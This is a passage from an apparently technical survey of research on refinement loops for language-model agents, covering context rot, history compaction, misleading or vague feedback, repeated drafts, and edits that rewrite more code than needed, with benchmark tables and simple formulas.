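In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer difficult questions by searching and reading documents. They ran four open models on three sets of questions, with up to 100 turns per question, and recorded how each run ended.

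Accuracy fell sharply as runs got longer, even though the context windows of 200,000 tokens or more were far from full. Most of the long runs ended with the model giving up or submitting a wrong answer that it had described as uncertain in its reasoning. On the BrowseComp question set, this happened in 58% of GLM-4.7's runs and 53% of Qwen3.5's.

By itself, this pattern is weak evidence that length does harm, since hard questions lead to both long runs and failures. But runs often ended this way even on questions the same model answered correctly in most of its other attempts, so the models were stopping short on questions they could solve. Telling GLM-4.7 to continue searching lowered its rate only from 58.2% to 57.8%.

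Xia and colleagues then changed the context itself. In one experiment, Qwen3.5 replaced its history with a summary whenever the context reached a set length. The table shows the results on BrowseComp.

| History | Average tool calls | Right answer | Gave up or gave an uncertain wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept in full | 21.7 | 35.0% | 53.4% | 0.0% |
| Summarised at 64,000 tokens | 41.7 | 45.0% | 20.2% | 16.0% |
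| Summarised at 48,000 tokens | 50.6 | 45.2% | 7.2% | 26.4% |
| Summarised at 32,000 tokens | 57.7 | 46.6% | 2.4% | 38.0% |

With the shortest limit, the model almost never stopped early, but most of the additional searching didn't produce an answer. Early stops fell by 51 percentage points, while runs that ended without an answer rose by 38 points and right answers rose by about 12. Accuracy was nearly the same at all three limits, so having summaries mattered more than their timing.

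Summaries shorten the context and also remove much of the record of failed searches, so the experiment with summaries doesn't separate the effects of length and past failure. To compare these effects, Xia and colleagues had a model label each step by whether the agent was struggling. Runs generally stopped early more often if they had more struggling than others of similar length, or if they were longer than others with similar amounts of struggling. Both length and past failure therefore seem to matter, though this is a correlation.

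### Small additions that make a model lose count

Even a little extra text can do harm if it separates information from the point where the model next needs it. Serval tested this with the ledger task described earlier, in which Qwen3 8B numbers each record as it arrives. In one version, a block of irrelevant text came before every new record. The program dropped each block after use, so at step 100 the context was only about 14% longer than usual.

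With the block, the model lost count in all 20 runs on each of two machines. It had never lost count without the block. Its work on the current record, which included adding two numbers, did not clearly change.

Relevant text caused the same problem. A list of the codes seen so far helped the model recognise duplicate records, but it made the model lose count in every run.

Serval then tested whether reminders could prevent or correct the miscounting in a shorter version with 200 steps. The model lost count in 15 of 20 runs with the irrelevant block alone, and in none when a reminder of the last correct number followed the block at every step. With neutral text of the same length in place of the reminder, the model lost count in 19 runs. A single reminder after the first mistake was unreliable. The model returned to the correct count for at least five steps in eight of 15 runs, but later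 lost it again in four of those eight.

This model is small and works without extended reasoning, so stronger models may not fail in exactly this way. But the remedy is easy to apply in a refinement loop, because the program can put the best score so far, the number of passing tests and any fixed rules next to the latest feedback in every round. It can't supply information it doesn't have, such as why an earlier fix failed.

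The duplicate records test memory over a long run more directly. Serval's model missed repeats that came 5 or 40 records after the original about as often late in the run as early on, but it missed 20 of 80 repeats that came 150 records after the original. It also wrongly flagged 1 of 3,860 new records as repeats in the first half of the run and 39 of 3,740 in the second. In a refinement loop, the equivalent mistakes would be retrying a failed idea and rejecting a new idea as already tried. Serval's design doesn't separate the effect of context length from the effect of the number of similar items in the context.

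### Is it the number of steps?

Mittal argues that agents get worse because they must carry out many dependent steps, not because the context is long. The argument rests on three artificial tasks: updating account balances, following a variable through a series of assignments, and applying edits to a short string. Each task had 2 to 32 operations, which the models received in three ways.

| Condition | What the model reads | Slope |
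|---|---|---|
| Natural | One operation per message, with the whole conversation kept | −0.44 |
| Compressed | One operation per message, with only recent messages and a carried-over state | −0.69 |
| Padded | All the operations in a single message | −0.40 |

The slope is the change in the log-odds of success, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, each time the number of operations doubles. At a slope of −0.44, each doubling multiplies the odds by $e^{-0.44}\approx0.64$, and at −0.69 it halves them. If a model succeeded on 80% of two-operation tasks, it would succeed on about 41% of 32-operation tasks at the first slope and 20% at the second.

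Shortening the contexts made the decline faster, which is evidence against long contexts as the cause. Putting all the operations in one message lowered success overall but left the rate of decline about the same, which suggests that the back-and-forth of a conversation wasn't the cause either. Mittal concludes that the cause is the number of dependent steps.

The results support the claim that many steps can cause failure without a long context, since 32 short operations take up little room. They don't show that long contexts are harmless, because no condition added text while keeping the number of operations fixed. As Mittal notes, the compressed condition both shortened the context and deleted the model's earlier reasoning, so a model with a wrong balance might have been unable to go back and recalculate it.

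The models are also old, and several are small, ranging from a Llama model with about one billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3 and including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. On a fourth task, where agents followed a hidden chain by making their own tool calls, seven of the nine models always succeeded when the chain had two steps, but none succeeded more than a third of the time when it had 16. A leading model of late 2026 could probably follow far longer chains.

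Both causes therefore appear to be real. Models can do worse when only the length grows, as in the tests with blank space, and they can fail over many steps even in a short context. A refinement loop is less exposed to the second problem than Mittal's tasks are, because feedback gives the model a chance to catch an error before building on it, but only if the feedback detects that error.

### When does cutting the history help?

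Shortening the history hurt performance in Mittal's experiment but improved it for Xia and colleagues' search agents and in the running-sum task, where a sliding window kept only the most recent turns. The difference may depend on whether the remaining context contained everything the model needed.

The program can safely delete the history $h_t$ if the task $x$, the current draft $y_t$ and the feedback $v_t$ are enough to choose the best next revision. Deleting it then removes distractions without losing useful information. If $h_t$ contains something useful that the other three don't, deleting it helps only if the benefit of a shorter context outweighs the loss of that information.

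In a loop that fixes type errors in a program, the compiler lists every remaining error after each edit. The current program and the current list usually contain all the information needed for the next edit, and the older lists mostly describe errors that are gone. This loop should therefore do better with a short history.

Now take a loop that tries to make a program faster and receives only a running time. The model tries processing the data in larger blocks, which is slower, and then storing intermediate results, which uses too much memory. It undoes both changes. The current program shows no sign that either attempt took place, so a model without the history may well try them again. (A fresh start, which removes the drafts too, carries the same risk.)

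Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, tested loops of this second kind. Their agents spent 100 rounds on each of ten machine-learning competitions and 50 rounds on each of 50 problems that involved speeding up GPU code. Every attempt received a score. The models were GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol and the older GPT-OSS-120B, with a 32,000-token context limit.

They compared three ways to fit the history within this limit. The first kept the most recent attempts in full and dropped the rest. The second merged older attempts into a running summary. The third, called folding, kept a short record of every attempt and let the model reopen any of them in full.

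| History | Average context, in tokens | Later attempts that set a new best | Average gain in final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent attempts in full | 18,400 | 10.2% | – |
| Running summary | 12,100 | 9.7% | +0.3% |
| Record of each attempt | 12,100 | 12.0% | +8.6% |

The running summary and the separate records took up about the same space, so context length can't explain the difference between them. Keeping only recent attempts left the model with about six attempts, while folding left it with records of 42. Folding gave the best final score for all three models on both benchmarks, with gains from 1.6% to 19.2%. These scores are for the best draft, so they cannot fall when later drafts are worse.

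During the first tenth of the rounds, all three methods beat their previous best in 35–36% of attempts. The records helped only later, when there was more history that could be lost.

Search loops fall between the two examples. A list of failed searches helps an agent avoid repeating them, but a long list also seems to make the agent stop early. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, found signs of both effects. With three open models, deleting the whole history whenever it reached 30% of the context window gave better results than keeping it, and replacing it with a summary at the same point was better still.

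### Compaction and when to do it

Compaction replaces a long history with a shorter summary. The same model usually writes the summary, and the program then starts a new context that contains the summary and an instruction to continue. Anything missing from the summary is gone from the context, though the agent may still be able to find it in a file. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) quotes one prompt with a request for "anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings etc."

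Many agents compact their context only when they have to, when the window is about 90–95% full. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that context rot is a reason to compact earlier. Other systems compact at regular intervals. Neither approach depends on what the model is doing at the time. In one example from Li and colleagues, a search agent had confirmed four facts that together pointed to the answer "Medusa mushroom". A summary at the wrong moment lost these facts, and the agent guessed "Morel Mushroom".

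Their system, SelfCompact, lets the model choose when to compact its context. At regular intervals, the program asks the model whether to compact and gives it a list of conditions. The model should compact if it has finished part of the task or is closing in on an answer, but not if it is stuck or in the middle of a derivation. It has to quote evidence from its own work for each condition. If it decides to compact, it writes a summary, and the program restarts it with the original question and that summary. Otherwise, the program removes the question about compaction and the work continues.

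The table gives average accuracy on three sets of search questions, as percentages.

| Model | Full history | History deleted at 30% of window | Summary at 30% of window | SelfCompact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 36.6 | 38.2 | 41.5 | 46.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 54.6 | 57.5 | 59.3 | 63.9 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 48.9 | 52.1 | 54.7 | 59.2 |

SelfCompact also cost roughly half as much per question as keeping the full history, because the model had less text to process. The method depended on its list of conditions for when to compact. When GLM-4.7-Flash could compact at any point without that list, its accuracy was 41.0%, about the same as with the fixed trigger.

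On competition maths, SelfCompact beat no compaction by up to 18.1 points, but that comparison favours SelfCompact, which in that case used about 93,000 tokens per question, compared with 16,000 without compaction. Its average advantage over summarising at fixed intervals, which used a similar number of tokens, ranged from 1.5 to 7.2 points across the four models tested.

Compaction can also turn right answers into wrong ones. Li and colleagues tracked a small Qwen model's answers through 12 summaries and found 1,486 changes from wrong to right and 1,009 from right to wrong. Skipping the summary whenever the current answer was right would have raised accuracy from 41.4% to 52.9%. Knowing which answers are right would take a perfect verifier, so 52.9% isn't a realistic target for better timing.

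### What summaries leave out

*CompAct-Bench* (2026) sorts the errors in failed runs after compaction into six overlapping kinds. A summary may omit something critical, distort a fact, commit too early to a conclusion, lose the solution to a problem, lose track of progress, or distort the goal or its constraints. These errors matter less when the agent can recover the information elsewhere.

Salle and colleagues tested this with coding agents that could save their work in files. They varied the threshold that triggered compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed with the threshold. On PaperBench, where agents write code to reproduce research papers, the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above.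 Its score stayed about the same on ProgramBench, where nearly everything the agent needs is in its files.

The ProgramBench instructions forbid copying the original program, using the internet and wrapping the original in new code. These rules were harder to recover because they appeared only in the first message, so they stayed in the agent's context only if each summary repeated them. The summary prompt asked for constraints, but on average 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51.

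About 36% of the rules survived ten compactions. If every rule had the same chance of surviving each compaction, the loss of about 31% at the first one would leave only 3% after ten. The difference between models probably explains much of this gap, because a model that regularly repeats the rules can carry them through many summaries.

The same pattern appeared in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost about 6% of users' requirements for what to build, but more than a third of their instructions about how to work or what to leave alone. A half-finished feature is visible in the code, whereas an instruction not to touch a certain file usually isn't.

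A full copy of the old context helps only if the agent uses it well. When Salle and colleagues saved one to disk before each compaction and told the agent where it was, no model improved, and GPT-5.3-Codex's PaperBench score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. OpenAI takes a similar approach in its coding agent, Codex, where GPT-6 Astra keeps running notes and can search its earlier contexts, partly because repeated summaries can lose the reason a fix failed. This resembles folding, which also keeps a brief record in the context and lets the agent retrieve the details.

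## Feedback that is misleading, vague or not acted on

Even with a short and accurate context, a round helps only if the feedback contains something useful and the model uses it to fix the output. Either condition can fail on its own, and the loop's score doesn't show which one did.

Let $u$ be the share of wrong drafts that get useful feedback. If the model repairs a share $c_1$ of those drafts and a share $c_0$ of the rest, the correction rate is

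$$c = u\,c_1 + (1-u)\,c_0.$$

With $u = 0.5$, $c_1 = 0.4$ and $c_0 = 0.1$, the correction rate is 0.25. Perfect feedback would raise it only to 0.4, because the model would still fail to act on good feedback 60% of the time.

### When the error message names a symptom

Suppose a shop's program reads prices from a file. The function that reads them can't handle the comma in "1,200" and returns `None`, Python's marker for a missing value. The program keeps running until another function adds up the order, when Python stops with the message `unsupported operand type(s) for +: 'int' and 'NoneType'` and points to the line with the addition.

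The message is accurate, but the bug is in a different function and perhaps a different file. A model that repairs the line in the message might make the sum skip missing prices. This stops the crash, but an order of 1,200 and 300 now comes to 300. The next round's feedback is then less helpful than the first, because a test of the total would report 300 instead of 1,500 without indicating that a value is missing. If no test covers the total, the loop stops while the program is still wrong.

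*DebugRepair* (2026) describes a real case from a Java program that turns numbers into shades of grey. The program raises any number below the lower limit to that limit and stores the result in a variable `v`, but then calculates the shade from the original number. For an input of −0.5, `v` is correctly 0, but the shade is −127, which causes an `IllegalArgumentException`. The exception concerns the illegal shade, and a patch based on it only hid the symptom. To address this, the paper has the model print intermediate values while the program runs. Seeing 0 next to −127 makes it easy to spot that the calculation uses the wrong variable.

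*Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) classifies faulty repairs and finds that the most common kind changes code that is related to the failure but isn't its cause. Giving the model more of the surrounding code can make this worse. *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) reports a case in SymPy, a Python library for mathematics, where the right fix was to add a missing check to one function. With extra files in its context, the model instead changed how another module raised exceptions.

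A model that finds the faulty code often still fails to fix it. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) examined 24 security bugs that the tool PatchAgent had failed to fix in ten runs. In nine cases, the tool never looked at the right place. In another nine, it started at the right line but moved elsewhere because of the surrounding code. In the remaining six, it stayed on the right line but kept producing patches that didn't compile or didn't stop the crash. Better error locations alone might therefore have helped with fewer than half of these bugs, though bugs that survive ten runs are unusually hard.

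### Requests to "improve it"

Some loops give the model no information about what is wrong. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) had four models write a first draft and then revise it 11 times, on 50 tasks each in programming, competition maths and scientific ideas. Some prompts were vague ("improve it", "make it better", "refine it"), while others asked for something specific, such as faster code, more readable code or more detail in each step of a proof.

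In programming, the better models did best on their first draft. Claude Sonnet 4 passed up to 90% of the tasks then, but pass rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth draft. The programs also got longer, and under vague prompts Claude's grew to more than 40 times their original length. Specific prompts changed the style of the code in the requested direction but didn't prevent the fall in pass rates.

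This is one of the steepest declines in the literature, and much of it probably comes from the set-up. After the first draft, the model was given only its previous output and the instruction to improve it, not the original task. A program's code rarely shows every requirement it has to meet, so the model could easily change something the tests depended on without knowing it. Most refinement loops keep the task in the context.

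The maths results went the other way. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 6.9% on the first draft to 40.5% on the last, averaged over all prompts. Much depended on the wording:

| Instruction in each round | Llama 3.1 8B's final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Elaborate on each step | about 82% |
| Make it better | about 44% |
| Improve it | about 34% |
| Try another method | at most 22% |
| Refine it | at most 16% |

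An accuracy of 82% is surprisingly high for such a small model on problems that Javaji and colleagues chose because they were difficult. A Gemini model graded all 12 drafts of a solution together, and it may have been too generous to long, detailed answers. Even so, results differed between near-synonyms such as "make it better" and "refine it", which is a reason not to read much into the result for any one vague prompt.

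None of these prompts told the model whether its draft was right. *FinLFQA* (Long, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a loop that did supply some outside information. Models answered questions about financial reports and wrote Python code for the calculations, and the loop ran the code and returned the results. Refinement made the code more likely to run but did little to improve the rest of the answer, where the only feedback was the model's own criticism. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) similarly finds that when a model repeatedly revises its answers without outside feedback, almost all of the benefit comes in the first pass.

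### Refining a mistaken query

Feedback can also be specific and still leave the underlying mistake in place. Suppose a model must write a database query to find customers who ordered in March, but it searches the deliveries table instead of the orders table. The feedback is that some of the dates look wrong. The model adjusts the date filter, then removes duplicate deliveries, then excludes returned parcels. Each change addresses a valid complaint, but the query will still be wrong after any number of such changes because it uses the wrong table.

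In *Reflective Reasoning for SQL Generation*, Mohr, Gandarela and colleagues (2026) studied a loop that translates questions into SQL, the standard language for database queries. The loop checks that each query runs and has a language model judge whether it matches the question. A critic then identifies the faulty part, and the system revises its instructions for the stage that produced that part. They found that in some runs, an early round introduced a table, join or filter that didn't belong, and later rounds refined it instead of removing it.

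On the Spider benchmark, most of the gains came in the first three rounds. DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy rose from 72.4% to 89.5%, and the smaller Qwen3 8B's rose from 59.5% to 78.4%. The strongest models then stayed level or slipped slightly, while Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B lost 5 to 8 points between the third and sixth rounds.

For accuracy to fall, correct queries have to become wrong, but refining a mistaken join explains only why a wrong query stays wrong. Since the loop stops once a query passes both checks, the checks probably rejected some correct queries and sent them back for revision, as LeanScorer did in *FormalRx*. If so, part of the decline comes from poor feedback rather than the extra rounds themselves.

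More precise feedback helped. With GPT-4o, accuracy on Spider was 90.7% when the feedback showed little more than whether the query was right, and 93.8% when it identified the faulty part. On BIRD, a harder benchmark, accuracy was 61.0% and 65.2% respectively. The detailed feedback also led to more rounds per query, 3.1 instead of 2.3 on Spider, so some of its advantage may come from the extra attempts.

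### What happens when the feedback is exact

Testing how well models act on feedback requires feedback that is correct and complete. Jiang and colleagues provided this in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* by using writing tasks with requirements that a simple program can check. After every draft, the program listed all remaining violations. The same rules decided whether the draft succeeded, so the feedback always matched the goal. The next section covers feedback that is accurate but about the wrong goal.

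There were three kinds of task, with 480 cases of each:

- Exact-length tasks required a text with a set number of words, between 10 and 500, that kept a few specified words or phrases. The feedback gave the current count, the target and the number of words to add or remove.
- Lexical tasks required certain words to appear, sometimes in a particular position or at the end of a sentence.
- Compositional tasks required a set number of sentences and either banned certain words or limited the length of each sentence.

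Each of 19 models attempted every case, with up to eight rounds of revision, for a total of 27,360 runs. The table shows the percentage of cases that some of the models solved.

| Model | Exact length, first draft | Exact length, final | Lexical, final | Compositional, final | Mean of final scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
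| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 88.1 | 42.9 | 86.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 | 43.0 | 65.4 | 98.5 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8 | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3 | 15.6 | 43.3 | 70.6 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

The loop clearly worked for the two best models on these tasks, as they almost never met an exact word count on the first draft but almost always did in the end. Many weaker models received equally exact feedback and still failed most of the time. Size was a poor predictor of success. Llama 3.1 8B, released in 2024, did better on average than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B and the newer Qwen3.7 Plus.

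Differences in the first draft don't explain the gaps. In one comparison, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B revised the same drafts, all written by Qwen. Llama reached the exact length in 84.6% of cases and Qwen in 15.8%. Llama kept a large lead in all six such comparisons.

The study uses first-success scores, which cannot show a decline. But another result suggests that declines were uncommon, at least among the seven models that Jiang and colleagues ran through outside providers, which include the strongest ones. These models failed in 650 exact-length runs. Those runs mostly stalled, and in 90.2% of them the final draft was as close to the target length as any earlier one.

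The exact-length tasks also show that gains don't have to shrink. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 29% of its unsolved cases in round 1, 45% in round 2, 58% in round 3 and 75% in round 4. All seven of these models solved at least as large a share of their remaining cases in rounds 5 and 6, on average, as in rounds 1 and 2, even though models solve the easy cases first here too, which lowers the share in later rounds. The likely reason is that a failed draft can still bring the text closer to the target, which makes the next correction smaller.

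Lexical tasks allowed less of this partial progress. DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 44.8% to 53.8% in the first four rounds and gained only one more percentage point in the last four.

### Over-correction, under-correction and no correction

Word counts make it possible to compare the requested change with the change the model made. Let $N$ be the target and $W(y_t)$ the number of words in draft $y_t$. The error $d_t$ and the change $a_t$ are

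$$d_t = W(y_t) - N, \qquad a_t = W(y_{t+1}) - W(y_t),$$

so the next error is $d_{t+1} = d_t + a_t$. Suppose the target is 100 words and the draft has 140. The feedback asks the model to remove 40 words, and the revision might turn out in any of these ways:

| New length | Change | Error after | Type of revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −40 | 0 | Exact correction |
| 120 | −20 | 20 too long | Under-correction |
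| 80 | −60 | 20 too short | Over-correction |
| 40 | −100 | 60 too short | Over-correction that enlarges the error |
| 150 | +10 | 50 too long | Change in the wrong direction, which also enlarges the error |
| 140 | 0 | 40 too long | No change in length |

A loop can still converge when the model over-corrects or under-corrects. If the model always changes the length by $k$ times the requested amount, then $d_{t+1} = (1-k)\,d_t$, and the error shrinks whenever $k$ is between 0 and 2. With a target of 100 words and a starting length of 140, $k = 0.5$ gives lengths of 120, 110 and 105, and $k = 1.5$ gives 80, 110 and 95. Over-correction makes the loop diverge only when $k$ is above 2. With $k = 2.5$, the text goes from 140 words to 40 and then to 190.

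Real models don't behave this regularly. Jiang and colleagues gave ten models the same texts and asked them to add or remove between 1 and 50 words. Qwen3 32B tended to remove too many words and add too few. For every request from removing 10 words to adding 20, the median change from Qwen3 30B-A3B was zero. A model like that can get close to the target and then stay short of it or over it, however often the feedback repeats the remaining difference.

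Failing to change the length did more harm than changing it inaccurately. Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction for 90% of requests, but increased the error for 21%. (An edit can do both if it overshoots far enough.) Qwen3 8B increased the error for only 14%, but left the length unchanged for 50%. In the full loop, Llama solved 79.4% of the exact-length cases and Qwen solved 9.6%. A model that keeps changing the length gets new feedback and can recover from an overshoot.

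Qwen3 8B apparently represented the feedback internally. A simple classifier that read the model's activations just before the revision correctly identified whether the draft was too long or too short 88% of the time. This doesn't show that the model used the information when writing.

### Returning to an earlier draft

Recurrence is the return of a loop to a failed draft it has already produced. Jiang and colleagues counted it only when two drafts were identical down to the last character. Even by this strict definition, it happened in most of the failed runs:

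| Type of task | Failed runs | Share with a repeated draft | Share ending in three identical drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact length | 5,272 | 84.8% | 55.4% |
| Lexical | 4,805 | 78.7% | 48.9% |
| Compositional | 2,093 | 90.2% | 71.2% |

Some of the other failed runs ended in a cycle. For example, one draft might be three words too long, the next might be two words too short, and the third might repeat the first.

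Most of these failures come from 12 open models that Jiang and colleagues ran themselves, without thinking mode and with random sampling turned off, so the models always chose the most likely next token. This makes exact repeats more common than in a loop that samples at random, so the percentages don't carry over directly to a typical coding agent. A strong model can have a high recurrence rate among its failures and still rarely repeat itself, because it rarely fails.

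Among exact-length runs still unsolved after round 4, Jiang and colleagues found that those with more repeated drafts were less likely to succeed in rounds 5 to 8, after adjusting for the model, the current error and earlier progress. The odds of success when every revision had been a repeat were about 5% of the odds with no repeats. This doesn't show that repetition causes failure, because a model may return to an old draft when the case is too hard for it, and the adjustment can't fully rule that out.

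Giving the loop more rounds rarely helped. Jiang and colleagues continued 144 failed runs from six small models to round 32. Twelve succeeded, ten of them from Llama 3.1 8B, and 19 ran out of context.

### Escaping repetition without finishing the task

In the history-removal experiment mentioned earlier, Jiang and colleagues took 83 Llama 3.1 8B runs and 120 GLM-4 9B runs that had repeated a draft in round 3 or later. They continued each run twice, once with the full history and once without it.

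| Outcome | Effect of removing history, Llama | Effect of removing history, GLM |
|---|---|---|
| Next draft is new | +42.2 points | +49.2 points |
| Next change is in the right direction | +32.5 | +25.0 |
| Next draft is closer to the target | +18.1 | +24.2 |
| Run repeats an old draft again later | −33.7 | −27.5 |
| Run eventually succeeds | +10.8 | +5.0 |

Removing the history clearly changed how the models revised, which is good evidence that the earlier drafts and feedback were keeping them stuck. The final success rate improved much less, from 10.8% to 21.7% for Llama and from 3.3% to 8.3% for GLM, so most runs still failed. Llama's gain was nine runs out of 83, just short of statistical significance in one of the study's tests ($p = 0.064$).

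Ending the repetition gives the model another chance to act on the feedback, but it doesn't make the model better at doing so. GLM had solved only 10.4% of exact-length cases in the main experiment, and a clean context couldn't make it good at counting words.

The effect on repetition also varied by task. In nine further combinations of model and task, removing the history changed the rate of escape from repetition by between −60.6 and +36.0 points. Many of the negative results arose because, when a model repeats its first draft straight away, deleting the history recreates the exact prompt that led to the repeat. With those cases excluded, escape became more common in seven of the nine combinations. Final success changed by between −1.4 and +6.2 points in eight of the nine, and the ninth had only 11 runs.

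### Critiques written with the answer in hand

Counting words is a narrow skill, so failures at it might be weak evidence about reasoning. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on harder material, including maths contests, graduate-level science and general knowledge. When a model answered wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini wrote a critique using the correct answer and, where one existed, the full solution. A filter removed the answer from the critique. The tested model then tried again with all its earlier answers and critiques in the context, for up to ten rounds.

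Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below the accuracy of a model that acted on every sound critique. The best models ended 15–25% short of that target on the 2024 AIME, and the shortfall on the science questions was 3–8%. Accuracy could not fall, because the loop never revised a correct answer.

To find the reason, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify the errors that remained. They attributed 62.8% to 100% of these errors to resistance to feedback, meaning that the model didn't incorporate a critique that was clear and accurate. Poor critiques accounted for up to 30.8%. Human readers agreed with o4-mini's labels in 96% of the cases they checked.

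"Resistance" may be too strong a word for some of these failures. A model may accept a correct critique that the third step of a proof is wrong and still be unable to find the right step. The experiment doesn't distinguish a model that ignores the critique from one that tries to follow it and fails.

The multiple-choice results are harder to excuse, because the science questions have only four options and a model that ruled out each wrong answer would solve every question by its fourth attempt. Llama 4 Maverick, told only that its answer was wrong, reached about 86% after ten rounds. Models often kept returning to the same one or two options. As with the failed drafts described earlier, labelling an answer as wrong doesn't stop it from influencing the model.

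With critiques from GPT-4.1 mini instead of the bare verdict, Maverick's accuracy rose from about 86% to 96.5% on the science questions and from about 47% to 73.3% on AIME. Accuracy rose further, but remained below the target, when the program drew 25 answers in each round and discarded any the model had already tried.

The cause remains unclear. Models were no more resistant to feedback when they had been confident in their first answer, when the question was about a well-known subject, or when it needed more reasoning steps. Different models also got stuck on different questions. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

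Some models may barely use the feedback, and one way to test this is to replace it with different feedback. *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026) studied a loop in which a model locates an object in a picture by giving the coordinates of a box, sees the box drawn on the picture and then adjusts it. The experimenters secretly replaced the drawn box with the correct one or a clearly wrong one. The paper concludes from the responses that the model wasn't reading the drawn box.

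*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang et al., 2026) shows that using feedback is partly a separate skill from solving tasks unaided. The paper compares how often models solved a task within five independent attempts and within five attempts with feedback after each failure. On a set of programming problems, detailed test results widened the gap between the best and worst model from 10.8 points to 51.7. On a set of complex instructions, feedback narrowed the gap from 33.3 points to 6.7.

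Feedback also made some hard tasks much easier. On questions that required specialist reasoning, independent attempts solved at most about 14%, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 solved 50% within five attempts with feedback. But Yen, Yang and colleagues also found that some revisions left the reported problem in place, and that some models resubmitted the same attempt unchanged. Other revisions fixed every problem in the feedback but failed because they broke a requirement that the previous draft had met.

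### Rewriting instead of repairing

One way to break things that already work is to rewrite them. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) measures how often models do this. It takes working programs, inserts between one and four small bugs, and asks a model to fix them with as few changes as possible. Suppose there are $k$ bugs, and the smallest fix for bug $i$ changes $|E_i|$ lines. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the model fixed that bug and 0 if it didn't, and let $|\hat E|$ be the number of lines the model changed. Then

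$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|\hat E|}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,|E_i|, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i.$$

If a program has two one-line bugs and the model fixes both by rewriting ten lines, its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.2. If it changes one line and fixes one bug, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5. (The published scores are slightly more lenient, since they tolerate a line or two of extra editing per bug.)

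The table gives results, as percentages, for a harder set of bugs that span several lines.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Programs that pass all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.8 | 83.4 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.9 | 83.0 | 84.3 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 37.1 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

GPT-5.5 passed the tests more often than Claude Opus 4.7, but a larger share of its changes were unnecessary, which a score based only on tests would not show.

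Test results did not make models' edits more precise in an experiment on 500 programs with one-line bugs. Models could revise up to three times, seeing either only their failed attempts or the tests and error messages as well. Both kinds of loop fixed more bugs than a single attempt did, but precision stayed the same or fell, and it was often lower with the test results than without them. The paper suggests that models responded to a failed test by rewriting more of the program instead of using the test to locate the bug. Even Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a precision of only about 50%.

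Every line a model rewrites is another chance to introduce an error. In a sample of repairs that contained some correct edits but still failed the tests, 39.2% had fixed all the original bugs and added new ones. In a loop, the next round's feedback is then about those new errors. An unnecessary change does no harm by itself if the program still works, and rewriting can be the right choice when the whole approach is wrong. This benchmark can't measure that benefit because its programs are correct apart from the inserted bugs.

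Without the instruction to change as little as possible, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 points, and GPT-5.1-Codex's stayed below 20%.

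## Damage that the feedback does not measure

Making only the quickest patch that clears each failure can also damage a program, even though it is the opposite of unnecessary rewriting. The program's score can still rise, because tests check what the code does and not how it is written.

### One special case per round

Suppose a model is writing a function that converts durations such as "45m" to minutes. The first draft handles only minutes. In round 1 the test for "2h" fails, so the model adds an `if` for hours. In round 2 the test for "1h30m" fails, so the model adds an `if` for hours followed by minutes. All the tests now pass. Each piece of feedback was accurate and led to a correct fix.

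Then users ask for support for days. The tests for "2d", "1d6h", "1d30m" and "1d6h30m" fail one after another, and the model adds a branch for each. Weeks need eight more, so the function now has a separate branch for each of the 15 combinations of four units. With a table of units and a loop that reads one number and one letter at a time, days and weeks would each have needed one new table entry. But both versions get the same test results, and adding a branch is always the quickest way to fix the current failure.

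If the feedback does not measure some quality of a draft, the model has little reason to restore that quality once it is gone, so the correction rate $c$ is close to zero. With $c = 0$ and a corruption rate of $g$, the share of drafts that still have the quality after $t$ rounds is $(1-g)^t$. At a corruption rate of 5%, 60% of drafts still have it after ten rounds and 36% after twenty. Setting $c = 0$ gives the worst case, since a model sometimes notices such damage by itself.

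### SlopCodeBench

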